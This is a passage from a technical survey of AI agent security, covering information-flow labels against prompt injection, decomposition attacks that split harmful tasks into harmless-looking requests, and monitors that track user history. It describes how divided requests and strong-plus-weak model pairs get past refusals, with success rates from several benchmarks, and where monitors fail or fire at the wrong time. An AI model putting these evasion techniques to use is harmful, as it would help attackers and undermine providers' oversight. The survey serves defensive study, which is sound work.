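The benefit was smaller in publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 improved from 31% to 38%. Checking the source also didn't reliably protect confidential material. In seven publishing tasks with genuinely sensitive content, GPT-5.4 leaked it three times with the checking instructions and twice without them.

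Xiao supplied correct trust labels, which a real system would have to produce for itself. Forging the labels made little difference in the document tasks, probably because the agents could still look up the real approval status. When he also changed the official record, the agents stopped in 93 to 100% of the tasks, which was correct given the changed record. Checking a warning against the record is therefore safe only if the people who can write warnings can't also edit the record.

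## Can software carry a label that the text loses?

Hu found that a model that rewrites a note can drop its "unverified" label, even when the label is in a separate data field. Information-flow control keeps labels where no model can rewrite them. The software that runs the agent labels each piece of data, works out a label for anything the agent makes from that data, and checks the labels before the agent acts.

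### How the labels work

A label usually has two parts. One lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it came from a trusted source. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an introduction for developers, describes three steps:

1. The software labels every piece of data that the agent takes in.
2. When the agent makes something from several pieces, the software gives the result the most restrictive combination of their labels.
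3. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

Let a label be (R, t), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is trusted or untrusted, with untrusted as the lower value. Two labels combine as

(R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

When software combines two labelled texts, someone may read the result only if they could read both sources, and the result is trusted only if both sources were. The label doesn't depend on the wording, so a model could paraphrase a confidential note a hundred times and the result would still be labelled confidential.

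*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out two basic policies. The confidentiality policy lets an agent send data only to people allowed to read it. The integrity policy lets an agent take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. This guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them.

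### A blocked post

Suppose Ana and Ben work in customer support, and Ana asks an agent to look into a fault. The agent reads a public web page about the fault, then a confidential ticket that Ben wrote and that only he and Ana may read. It writes a summary and tries to post it on a public forum.

| Step | Permitted readers | Trust | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | Everyone | Trusted | None needed |
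| Agent reads the web page | Everyone | Untrusted | Allowed |
| Agent reads the ticket | Ana and Ben | Untrusted | Allowed |
| Agent writes the summary | Ana and Ben | Untrusted | Allowed |
| Agent tries to post the summary | Ana and Ben | Untrusted | Blocked |

The post fails the confidentiality policy because everyone can read the forum. It also fails the integrity policy because the web page might have contained an instruction to publish the ticket. The software would block the post even if the summary took nothing from the ticket, since it tracks what the agent read but not which parts the agent used.

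If the agent had never opened the web page, its context would have been confidential but trusted. Some systems release data that passes either policy, on the assumption that the user wanted any action taken without outside influence. Such a system would let the agent publish Ben's ticket. Accepting either policy stops an attacker from causing a leak, but the model can still cause one by mistake. Requiring both policies also prevents mistaken leaks, but blocks more legitimate work.

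### From CaMeL to APPA

CaMeL, an early design from 2025, separates planning from reading. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern behind it, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the actions but never sees untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content but can't act. If a user wants an email summarised and sent to Ben, the privileged model plans to fetch the email, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send Ben the result. The privileged model handles the email and the summary only as named variables, so an instruction hidden in the email can't change the recipient.

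According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python and checks each tool call based on where its data came from. The paper argues that Python is a poor choice because its flexibility makes it hard to guarantee in advance where information will go.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides less from the planning model. It puts data behind a variable only if revealing the data would make the label on the agent's context more restrictive. The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers, such as whether any email requests a meeting. A yes or no gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

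A blocked agent still has a task to finish. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that no amount of further reading can clear a block caused by a label, because combining labels only ever tightens them. Their system therefore tells the agent which permitted routes remain. Depending on why the call failed, the agent may be able to:

- complete a required earlier step
- get approval for that exact call from a person, a fixed rule or another model
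- pass the data through an approved tool, such as one that removes personal details
- do the risky reading in a temporary branch, a copy of the agent whose context the software later discards.

In the support example, Ana could approve the post. Her approval wouldn't change the summary's label, so posting it again would need a new approval. Or a branch could have read the web page and returned only an error code. APPA can limit a branch to returning values such as bounded numbers or choices from a fixed list, which leaves an attacker little room to pass on instructions. But a manipulated branch can still return the wrong code, and the operator has to decide whether to treat its answers as trusted.

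### Security and task completion

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extended labels to the shell, the command line through which agents run programs and change files. The table lists its results alongside those for FIDES and APPA, but the tasks and models differ, so the results are hard to compare directly.

| System and test | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks | Successful attacks with label checks |
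|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo benchmark | 84% | 50% | 0 |
| Flowsh, office tasks, nobody to approve exceptions | 94% | 59% | 0 of 40 |
| Flowsh, office tasks, ideal approver | 96% | 88% | 0 of 45 |
| APPA, Bench-Corp office workflows | 90–92.5% | 88–90% | 0 of 600 |

The FIDES percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four settings, with GPT-4o as the model. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Adding label checks to that agent stopped them all but cut its task completion to 42%. Hiding data selectively, as FIDES does, raised completion by only eight percentage points, though with o1, a stronger model, the gain was 16 points. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field in which the benchmark plants attacks, so the absence of successful attacks shows that enforcement works when the labels are right.

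Kim and colleagues used GPT-6.2 Sol and assumed that once planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything it produced. The model's own resistance therefore did not contribute to Flowsh's zero. The 88%, however, depends on an ideal approver who refused every attack and allowed everything else. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that real users of Claude Code approve about 93% of permission requests.

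Labels may help people by interrupting them less. Flowsh made 1.2 requests per completed office task, compared with 6.7 for a system without labels that asked about every action it couldn't show to be safe. In 39 of the 45 attack runs, the first request concerned the attack. The researchers haven't tested whether people make better decisions as a result.

Much of APPA's task completion came from its routes around a block. One model finished 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks with the full system, 56.5% without branches and 35% without suggested routes. No attack succeeded in any of these versions. Kravchenko and colleagues also ran two configurations based on FIDES, which completed 36 to 46% of tasks and let 26 to 35% of attacks through. But they wrote the policies for those configurations themselves and left out rules that the tasks depended on, such as exact recipients and the order of steps,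 so the comparison is weak evidence of what FIDES could do with suitable policies. On a second benchmark, AgentThreatBench, APPA completed 64 to 77% of tasks and stopped all 720 attacks.

### Accumulating and relaxing labels

Label checks interfere mainly with tasks that mix confidential and untrusted data, as Ana's did. When nobody could approve exceptions, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data, but only 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and confidential data.

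Flowsh also stores labels with files, so an agent that opens a file in a new session inherits the file's restrictions. The label remains even if compaction removes the conversation in which the agent created the file. Overly strict labels also persist. Labels can be too strict because Flowsh gives each file only one and treats everything a command opened as an influence on everything it wrote, even files it never read.

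A more precise system would tighten a label only for inputs that affected the result. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much each earlier word influenced the output, and a language model uses that estimate to make the final decision. This could avoid many needless blocks. But if the estimate and the model both miss a connection, confidential data gets out, so the guarantee is weaker than with strict labels.

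*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) also lets a model decide whether to relax a label, in a separate call that receives only the protected records and the proposed output. The model returns "safe" only if the output is unrelated to every protected record. Excluding the rest of the conversation removes most opportunities to plant instructions, though the proposed output could still contain planted instructions.

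Even strict labels don't cover what an observer could infer from an agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues track only the data that the agent passes on directly. If an agent books a clinic appointment only when a confidential file mentions an illness, the booking reveals something about the file. Blocking every such inference would stop the agent from taking almost any visible action after reading confidential data.

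### Wrong labels and lost labels

All these calculations start from labels that someone assigned, and a missing label can be as harmful as a wrong one. Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework in May 2026. If a developer forgets to label a tool, that version treats the tool's data as trusted and public, the most permissive label possible, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more work, and Microsoft asks developers whether they would accept that.

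Broad labels can also be wrong in particular cases. GitHub's experimental labels mark files and issues from private repositories (stores of project files) as private and trusted. If a colleague pastes a stranger's bug report into a private repository, any instructions hidden in it are labelled trusted too.

A person can remove a label without noticing. If Ana copies the blocked summary into an email, she copies only the words, because the label is stored in the agent's software or with a file. Another agent that reads the email will label it according to its own rules, which may not take the ticket into account.

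### Hedges and standing rules

Software can carry a label correctly while the text it covers becomes false. Suppose an agent summarises Ben's ticket and changes "a customer's data may have leaked" to "a customer's data leaked". Both versions get the same label, and Ben is allowed to read either. In a more extreme case from Costa and colleagues, an email contains an instruction to produce an empty summary. The quarantined model follows the instruction, and FIDES can correctly label and deliver the empty result.

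A developer could add "unconfirmed" as a third part of the label. That word would apply to the whole summary, including any firm facts, and the sentence would still lack "may". The source verdicts in the citation experiments had a similar role.

Labels help more with unverified authorisations. Hu's monitors had only the wording of a claim, whereas a label still marks the claim as untrusted even if a summary drops the word "unverified". The integrity policy then blocks any consequential action based on that claim.

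A standing rule needs different protection. Yue's instruction to wait for her approval came from a trusted user who was entitled to read it. If compaction dropped the instruction, the summary's label would stay the same, and the software would have no basis for blocking an action. Pinning the instruction would restore its words. An operator could also write a policy that deleting an email always requires approval, which the software would enforce whatever the summary contained. That works for rules about particular tools, but an instruction such as "keep the changes small" is much harder to write as a policy.

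### Labels between organisations

Inside one company, the same team can assign and enforce the labels. But agents increasingly use other organisations' tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP messages have a `_meta` field for extra information, which Microsoft and GitHub have used in prototypes to send labels with tool calls and results. MCP's documentation already includes a final standard for using this field to carry tracing data, which tracks a request through several systems.

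Software that receives a label may ignore it. Ordinary client programs ignore `_meta` entries they don't recognise, according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog in March 2026. MCP lets the operator of a tool describe the tool's behaviour, for example as read-only, but clients must treat these descriptions as unreliable hints unless they trust the operator. A proposal for standard trust and sensitivity markings was still a draft. GitHub's code only defines the labels and leaves enforcement to a separate service, according to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026).

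For labels to work between organisations, a protocol would need at least:

- names for readers and trust levels that both sides understand, since "Ana and Ben" may identify nobody at another company
- proof of who assigned the label, such as a signature, though as with C2PA this wouldn't show that the label is correct
- a strict default for data that arrives without a label
- an obligation on the recipient to enforce the label and pass it on.

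Each request also has to include the evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that MCP's newer design lets any copy of a server handle any request, so no single component has access to a whole interaction.

In SPIDES, a system for agents that use web browsers, website operators label parts of their pages. A shop might mark customer reviews as untrusted and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. Each user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and the software ignores labels from all others. Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES with five models on 28 websites they had built and labelled themselves. It blocked every attack, and the agents completed 67 to 86% of the harmless tasks. Real operators would have to add these labels and keep them accurate. Anything they leave unlabelled on a trusted site counts as trusted and public unless it inherits a label from the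 section around it.

Labels can also disappear where two protocols connect. In *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) built formal models of five ways to connect agent systems, such as a bridge between MCP and A2A, a protocol agents use to delegate work to one another. They checked 21 security properties and found that 20 could fail. For example, an action that needs the user's consent under one protocol could go through another that has no consent step. The bridge's own actions could also be missing from both protocols' audit records.

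These models contain only a few agents, and Zheng and Zhang chose the properties themselves. The results show what the specifications permit, not how often deployed systems fail. Zheng and Zhang didn't model information-flow labels, but a bridge that copied a message's text and left out `_meta` would deliver the text without its label. If the receiving system then used the Agent Framework's default, it would treat a confidential summary based on an untrusted web page as trusted and public.

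## Can answers that are each safe add up to something harmful?

An answer can keep its wording, source and label and still contribute to harm when someone combines it with other answers. In the ibuprofen example, two sound pieces of advice could accidentally add up to too high a dose. In a decomposition attack, someone deliberately pursues a harmful goal through requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers.

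A puzzle hunt can have the same structure without the harm. Suppose the organisers provide an assistant that answers general knowledge questions but must not reveal the final password. A player asks for the password, and the assistant refuses. The player then asks for the capitals of Norway, Poland and Portugal, and the assistant answers Oslo, Warsaw and Lisbon, whose initials spell the password, OWL.

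No single answer broke the rule. To protect the password, the assistant would have had to refuse ordinary geography questions. The instruction to read the initials was on the player's clue sheet, which the assistant never saw. If the player had put each question to a different assistant, each would have had only one letter.

Still, each answer brought the player closer to the password. If the password could be any three letters, there were 26³ = 17,576 possibilities at the start, 676 after the first answer, 26 after the second and one after the third. A check of the third answer alone would miss this, because that answer is just the name of a city.

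Rewording a forbidden request is different from splitting it into harmless questions. For example, the player could ask the assistant to pretend to be an organiser and read out the answer sheet. If that worked, the reply would contain the password, and a filter that searched replies for "OWL" would catch it. Rewording therefore succeeds only if a safeguard fails, which isn't true of the three geography questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists rephrasing a request and breaking it into smaller steps as separate ways of getting harmful outputs.

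Governments faced this problem long before chatbots. Under a US rule reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the individual items don't. But officials can apply the rule only to a compilation they know about. An AI provider has the separate answers, but the combination may exist only in the attacker's notes.

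### Combining a strong model with a weak one

*LLM Censorship* (2023) used the name "mosaic prompts" for an attack on language models in which a user collects permissible outputs from separate conversations and combines them into an impermissible one. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, which would limit the attack to people with some skill.

A second model can do part of that work. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker ones that often don't. On 300 harmful programming tasks, Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded on at most 3.3%, but together they succeeded on 43%. Dividing the work between two calls to the same model barely helped, so the gain came from combining the two models' strengths.

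Other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus, while Llama 2 13B reached only 4% even with Opus. These models are now old, and GPT-4 judged the results. The study's lasting point is that a developer who tested Opus alone would have found no problem, and Opus did nothing wrong in the combination either.

Unlike in the puzzle hunt, the weak model's final output was harmful in itself, so a filter on that model could have caught it. But anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the filter out.

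### The 2025 benchmark of covert misuse

A divided request matters less if the attacker's own weak model could have done the job. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore measured misuse uplift, the extra success that a guarded model adds. For a set of tasks T,

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack is the share of tasks completed with the attack and r_weak the share that the weak model completes alone. To measure this, the researchers needed questions that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse and strong models without such safeguards can answer. Of 4,800 computer-generated candidates, 50 multiple-choice biology questions passed every filter.

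The table shows the share of these questions answered correctly. For reworded and divided requests, it gives the best result among the versions the researchers tried.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Reworded | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
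| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 82% |

When asked directly, GPT-5 scored below chance because refusals counted as wrong answers. The weak model alone scored close to chance, so the uplift with GPT-5 is smaller than the rise from 1% to 51% suggests. The weak model's score was low partly because the researchers had discarded questions that weak models tended to get right.

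Dividing the request outperformed rewording it by the widest margin on GPT-5, the model that was hardest to misuse by asking directly. It had no advantage on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which answered most of the questions anyway. GPT-5's safeguards still had some effect, since it answered only 48% of the smaller questions.

The gain from dividing questions seems to come from avoiding refusals, rather than from the improvement that working through a problem in parts can bring. Dividing questions that the guarded model was willing to answer directly lowered accuracy. A safety classifier that read one request at a time was also worse at detecting divided requests than reworded ones.

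These figures measure knowledge on a multiple-choice test, and carrying out a harmful project takes much more than that. The researchers treated agreement among several strong models as a sign that an answer was correct, so some answers marked correct may be wrong.

### DecompBench

Agents can carry out projects as well as answer questions. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested seven agents on DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks set in a simulated workplace with real software, including a database, file storage and a code repository. Most involve more than one of these services.

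Each agent received every task in two forms, as a single request and as a series of requests, six on average. The conversation was cleared after each request in the series, leaving only the changes the agent had already made to files and records. A task counted as completed if every required change was in place at the end, and as refused if the agent declined the whole task or any one part.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, whole | Completed, divided |
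|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

Six agents refused 88.3 to 96.4% of the whole tasks but 5.5 to 16.6% of the divided ones. They completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and 43 to 68% of the divided ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B changed less because it had refused few of the whole tasks. Refusals fell in all eight categories of harm for every agent.

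The refusal rate for a single request is lower still, because one refusal anywhere in the series counts against the whole task. If each of six requests has the same independent chance q of a refusal, then GPT-5.6-sol's rate of 16.6% gives

(1 − q)⁶ = 0.834

and q is about 3%. Some of those refusals may have been good judgement about a single request. Three safety classifiers labelled about 97% of the 1,522 parts harmless, which leaves 40 to 50 that looked suspicious even in isolation. Spread across different tasks, that would be enough to affect up to a fifth of them.

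GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 refused more of the divided tasks and completed fewer than the smaller models from the same companies. Safety training explains only part of the difference in completion, because Claude Opus 5 also failed 43% of the divided tasks without refusing, compared with 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' records and attributed these failures to overthinking. If they are right, making the agents better at ordinary work could also make them complete more of the harmful tasks.

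### A weak model that never refuses

An attacker has no reason to divide a task if a model without safeguards can do all of it. To test whether one could, the researchers gave the 253 tasks, undivided, to a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to remove its tendency to refuse. It refused none of them but completed none. It made only 5.9% of the required changes, less than any of the seven main agents, even though six of those refused most of the tasks. The capable agents therefore contributed something that this model lacked.

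The control would be stronger if the researchers had also given Llama the divided tasks. The individual requests are simpler than the whole tasks, and if a weak model could complete them, the attacker wouldn't need a capable agent. A larger open model without refusals might also complete some of the whole tasks, since Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 16% of them with its ordinary training intact.

### Why the remaining attempts failed

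When an agent failed to complete a divided task, it had usually made a mistake. Safety refusals accounted for 3 to 32% of these failures, depending on the agent, and errors accounted for the rest. For the six agents that refused most whole tasks, refusals accounted for at least 88% of failures on whole tasks.

The reversal follows from the design, because agents have little reason to refuse requests that look ordinary and are limited mainly by their ability. Their errors included sending badly formed commands to the software, entering incorrect values, failing to find a file and running out of time. No single cause accounted for more than 30% of any agent's errors. In 57% of the cases where GPT-5-mini made an error, its first mistake came in the last third of the series.

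Some attempts failed because an agent misread or overwrote a value from an earlier request. Lossy handoffs, which remove warnings from legitimate work, can therefore also hinder attackers. But they are poor protection, because developers have good reason to make agents better at keeping track of their work.

### How far the DecompBench results reach

The researchers designed every DecompBench task to be divisible, so the rates are a poor guide to harmful tasks in general. They also ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 tasks adapted from older benchmarks. Dividing those tasks had an effect in the same direction as on DecompBench, but a much smaller one. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals fell from 55% to 20% and its completions rose from 32% to 45%. GPT-5-mini's refusals fell from 46% to 24% and its completions rose from 33% to 49%.

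Financial crime and tampering with audit records make up nearly half of the tasks, and all the tasks are in English. A different mix of categories would change the overall averages, but it would matter less for the comparison between whole and divided tasks.

Automated judging is a smaller concern. About 75% of the checks applied fixed rules to the final state of the systems. GPT-4o judged at least part of the rest, and its verdicts matched one researcher's on 91% of a sample of 150. But a task counts as completed only if it passes every check, so a small share of wrong verdicts could change the result for a larger share of tasks.

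The simulated workplace probably made attacks easier in some ways, because it had no security staff to notice strange changes and no provider reviewing an account's earlier requests. But a program divided the tasks automatically, and a skilled person who could adapt after a failure might do better. Most of the agents, including the two newest from OpenAI and Anthropic, did each version only once, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

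### Would the agent notice if it remembered everything?

DecompBench makes the wording of each request more ordinary and also prevents the agent from seeing earlier requests. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, isolated the effect of hiding earlier requests by keeping the division into parts the same and varying how the parts reached the model. The nine models they tested succeeded in 18.7% of attempts when one prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session.

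Separation therefore doubled the success rate on average, but it made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Isak and Dressman used only two scenarios and counted an attempt as successful if an AI model judged that it had produced at least half of the components, so the order of the three averages is more informative than their exact size.

Coding agents seem to gain less from memory. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) gave nine agents 199 series of three routine-looking programming jobs that together could leave a security flaw in the finished software. A program, rather than an AI judge, tested whether the flaw was exploitable. The agents produced exploitable software in 53 to 86% of the series and refused only twice. Four of the agents were also asked directly for the same flaws, and they produced them in 0 to 20.4% of cases. The Claude models mostly refused these direct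 requests, while the GPT models mostly wrote secure code.

Steinberg and Gal then let the agents remember all three jobs. Exploitable results fell from 85.9% to 63.3% for GPT 5.3 and from 53.3% to 42.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, but only from 61.8% to 59.8% for GPT 5.4. Steinberg and Gal report that memory closed about half of the gap between divided and direct requests. Their figures imply a smaller share for the four agents that also received direct requests, from about 4% for GPT 5.4 to 35% for GPT 5.3.

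The high rates in this test come from series that the researchers kept after removing about half of the candidates. Still, an agent that can see every part often fails to detect what the parts produce together. A monitor that keeps a user's request history would have the same difficulty.

The flawed software at least stays in one place, so its owner can inspect the combined result, but in the puzzle hunt only the player has all three letters.

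### Attacks and training outside the benchmarks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group did this partly by dividing the work into tasks that each looked legitimate and partly by posing as security testers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this way of operating has since spread to every class of attacker the company has investigated.

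Harmless-looking answers can also add up to something harmful when another model is trained on them. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on a guarded model's harmless-looking answers closed about 40% of the gap in harmful ability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

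## Can checks on answers rule out harmful combinations?

Checking every answer or every agent separately can't rule out harmful combinations, even if each check is perfect. Checking the whole combination can, but that requires all the parts, and a provider often has only some of them.

### The smallest counterexample

The proof in *Safety is Non-Compositional* needs only three capabilities, which we can call a, b and c. One agent has a, another has b, and c is off limits. There is a single rule:

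a and b together → c

Let cl(A) be the closure of A, meaning everything an agent can reach by applying the rules to the capabilities in A until nothing new appears. Then

cl({a}) = {a}

cl({b}) = {b}

cl({a, b}) = {a, b, c}

Neither agent can reach c alone, because each lacks one of the two ingredients. Both pass a safety check, and together they reach c.

The theorem shows that knowing A and B are each safe isn't enough to conclude that A ∪ B is safe. Some pairs are still safe, though. For example, a third agent whose only capability, d, appears in no rule could join either of the others without risk. A group is unsafe only if its members together hold every ingredient of some route to a forbidden capability. If every rule needs just one ingredient, combining two safe agents is always safe, because the pair could reach only capabilities that one agent or the other could already reach alone.

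In 900 recorded runs of tool-using agents, 42.6% included a step that required several earlier results at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that such steps are common, but not how often the combinations are dangerous.

Any part of a safe combination is also safe, so it makes sense to test the combination. Given a complete list of rules, a program can compute the closure in time roughly proportional to the length of the list. A company that connects a dozen of its own tools could plausibly write that list, but nobody could write one for a chatbot, because its answers might combine with any fact in a library.

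### Why a list of approved agents is not enough

A company might instead try to list the agents that are safe to combine. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no such list can be exactly right. Its example uses numbered senders and receivers. A sender sends its own number and stops. A receiver runs a dangerous program if it gets a message with its own number, and otherwise stops. Each agent is harmless alone, because senders never run anything and a receiver on its own gets no messages.

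| | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 | Unsafe | Safe |
| Sender 2 | Safe | Unsafe |

Suppose the company allows a pair whenever both agents are on its list. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four should be on the list. But the list then also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe.

Listing only the senders would be safe, but it would exclude the two safe pairs. The company could approve pairs instead of single agents, though a hundred agents make 4,950 pairs, and groups of three would need their own tests.

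A reviewer who read receiver 1's code would probably reject it anyway. Franco and Gershenson also show a construction that is harder to catch, in which two programs each differ from a dangerous one but reproduce it exactly when one runs on the other's output. If two agents run one program each, a separate monitor on each agent will let its half through, even if both monitors can recognise the dangerous program perfectly. A single monitor with access to both agents could combine the halves, but the agents may belong to different organisations, each with its own safeguards.

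Even a monitor with full access could need a very long calculation. For agents with limited memory and running time, Franco and Gershenson prove that deciding safety is possible in principle but PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems. This result covers the worst case, and many real systems may be much easier to check.

### How much a series of answers gives away

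A provider could also measure how far each answer moves someone towards forbidden knowledge. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call this impermissible information leakage. Let p be the probability that a person gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and p′ the probability afterwards. Then

leakage = p′ log₂(p′ / p)

| Before | After | Leakage |
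|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.85 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.03 bits |
| 25% | 25% | 0 |

The probability rises ninefold in each of the first two rows, but multiplying by p′ gives the first rise a hundred times the weight of the second. The first rise counts for more because someone who is 90% sure can act on the answer, while someone who is 0.9% sure has learned little of use.

Suppose the provider limits the expected leakage of any single answer to ε. For k answers given in separate conversations, Glukhov and colleagues prove that

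total leakage ≤ kε + dependence

The last term measures how far later answers depend on earlier ones, given what the person believed at the start. If the answers are independent in this sense, the term is zero and the limits add up. A limit of 0.1 bits per answer then allows up to 2 bits over 20 answers. The puzzle hunt reaches the bound exactly, since its three letters contain log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits each and together reveal the whole 14.1-bit password.

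The bound is only an upper limit, and most answers leak nothing about any forbidden question. But to guarantee that 100 answers leak at most 1 bit in total, the provider would have to limit each one to just 0.01 bits. It would also need to know k, which it can't count if one person uses several accounts. And p differs from person to person, so the provider has to plan for the worst case among the people it has in mind, including experts who lack only one fact.

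Honest users pay for this. In the simplest mechanism that Glukhov and colleagues propose, the system returns the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank:

t = min(ε / L, 1)

L is the most that any single answer could leak. If L is 2 bits and ε is 0.1, t is 5%, so wherever the provider uses this mechanism, an honest user also gets an answer only one time in twenty.

A better mechanism would not restrict unrelated questions, and the researchers' more general bound allows for that. That bound limits usefulness mainly when an honest user wants to know the same thing as the attacker. For example, a toxicology student and a poisoner may need the same fact, and a limit strict enough to keep it from the poisoner would also keep it from the student.

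### Checks on one user's history

A stateless check uses only the current request, while a stateful check also uses earlier ones. A stateful check can cover one conversation, everything a user has ever asked, or the requests of all users. Wider checks can catch more combinations, but they require the provider to store and compare more of what people write.

Brown and colleagues tested detection as well as attacks in their 2025 benchmark of covert misuse. They report AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher suspicion score to a random harmful case than to a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

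The small safety classifier Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on the parts of divided requests when it judged them one at a time. Training it on examples of such parts raised this to 0.76. The researchers then simulated users with 10 to 400 requests each. The software kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and gave them to a model to judge together. This raised the trained Llama Guard's score only to 0.79, but a larger general model, Llama 3 70B, went from 0.71 to 0.86. A user's history therefore seems to help most when the model judging it is good at connecting the parts.

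A score of 0.86 still means many mistakes, and the monitors raised more false alarms when most of an attacker's requests were harmless. The harmless examples came from questions about similar hazardous subjects, so the test was harder than picking attackers out of ordinary traffic. But attackers are much rarer in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false. The test also assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to that person.

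### When a monitor raises the alarm

Because an alarm that comes after the damage is of limited use, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested when monitors raise the alarm as well as whether they do. Their benchmark has about 6,200 agent transcripts. In each harmful one, they marked a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that completes the goal. In one transcript, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends off the stolen data. An alarm at message 1 would be too early to justify, and one at message 71 would be too late.

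The table shows how four monitors, all using the model Gemma 4 26B, performed on divided requests. In the last two columns, the monitors could raise false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor does | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything so far, judges the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
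| Reads everything so far, judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes suspicious passages, then scores the quotes | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

By the usual measures, all four do well. But at best, half of the harmful conversations got their first flag inside the window.

Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. If the aim is to prevent harm, early is better than late, so the last column makes the monitors look worse than they are. The monitor with 17% often flagged the user's message just before the agent's harmful reply, and after adjusting for this, it did about as well as the one with 43%. Other early flags fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. These flags are harder to defend, because an honest user might take the same steps without going on to do anything harmful.

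The 10% false-alarm rate is a bigger obstacle to using these monitors. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is an attack and a monitor catches 95% of attacks. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 95 attacks and 9,990 harmless conversations, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be an attack. A provider could have people review the flagged conversations, but it couldn't reasonably block them all.

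With most models, the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28 to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as it reached the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider that keeps a history for each user might still want to record the attempt.

One Gemma model wrote all the agents' replies and tool results in the benchmark. AI raters marked where the harm began in the divided requests. When two different models labelled a sample of 40 transcripts, they chose the same message 67.5% of the time, so small differences in timing between monitors may not be meaningful.

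### Reading the answer with the question

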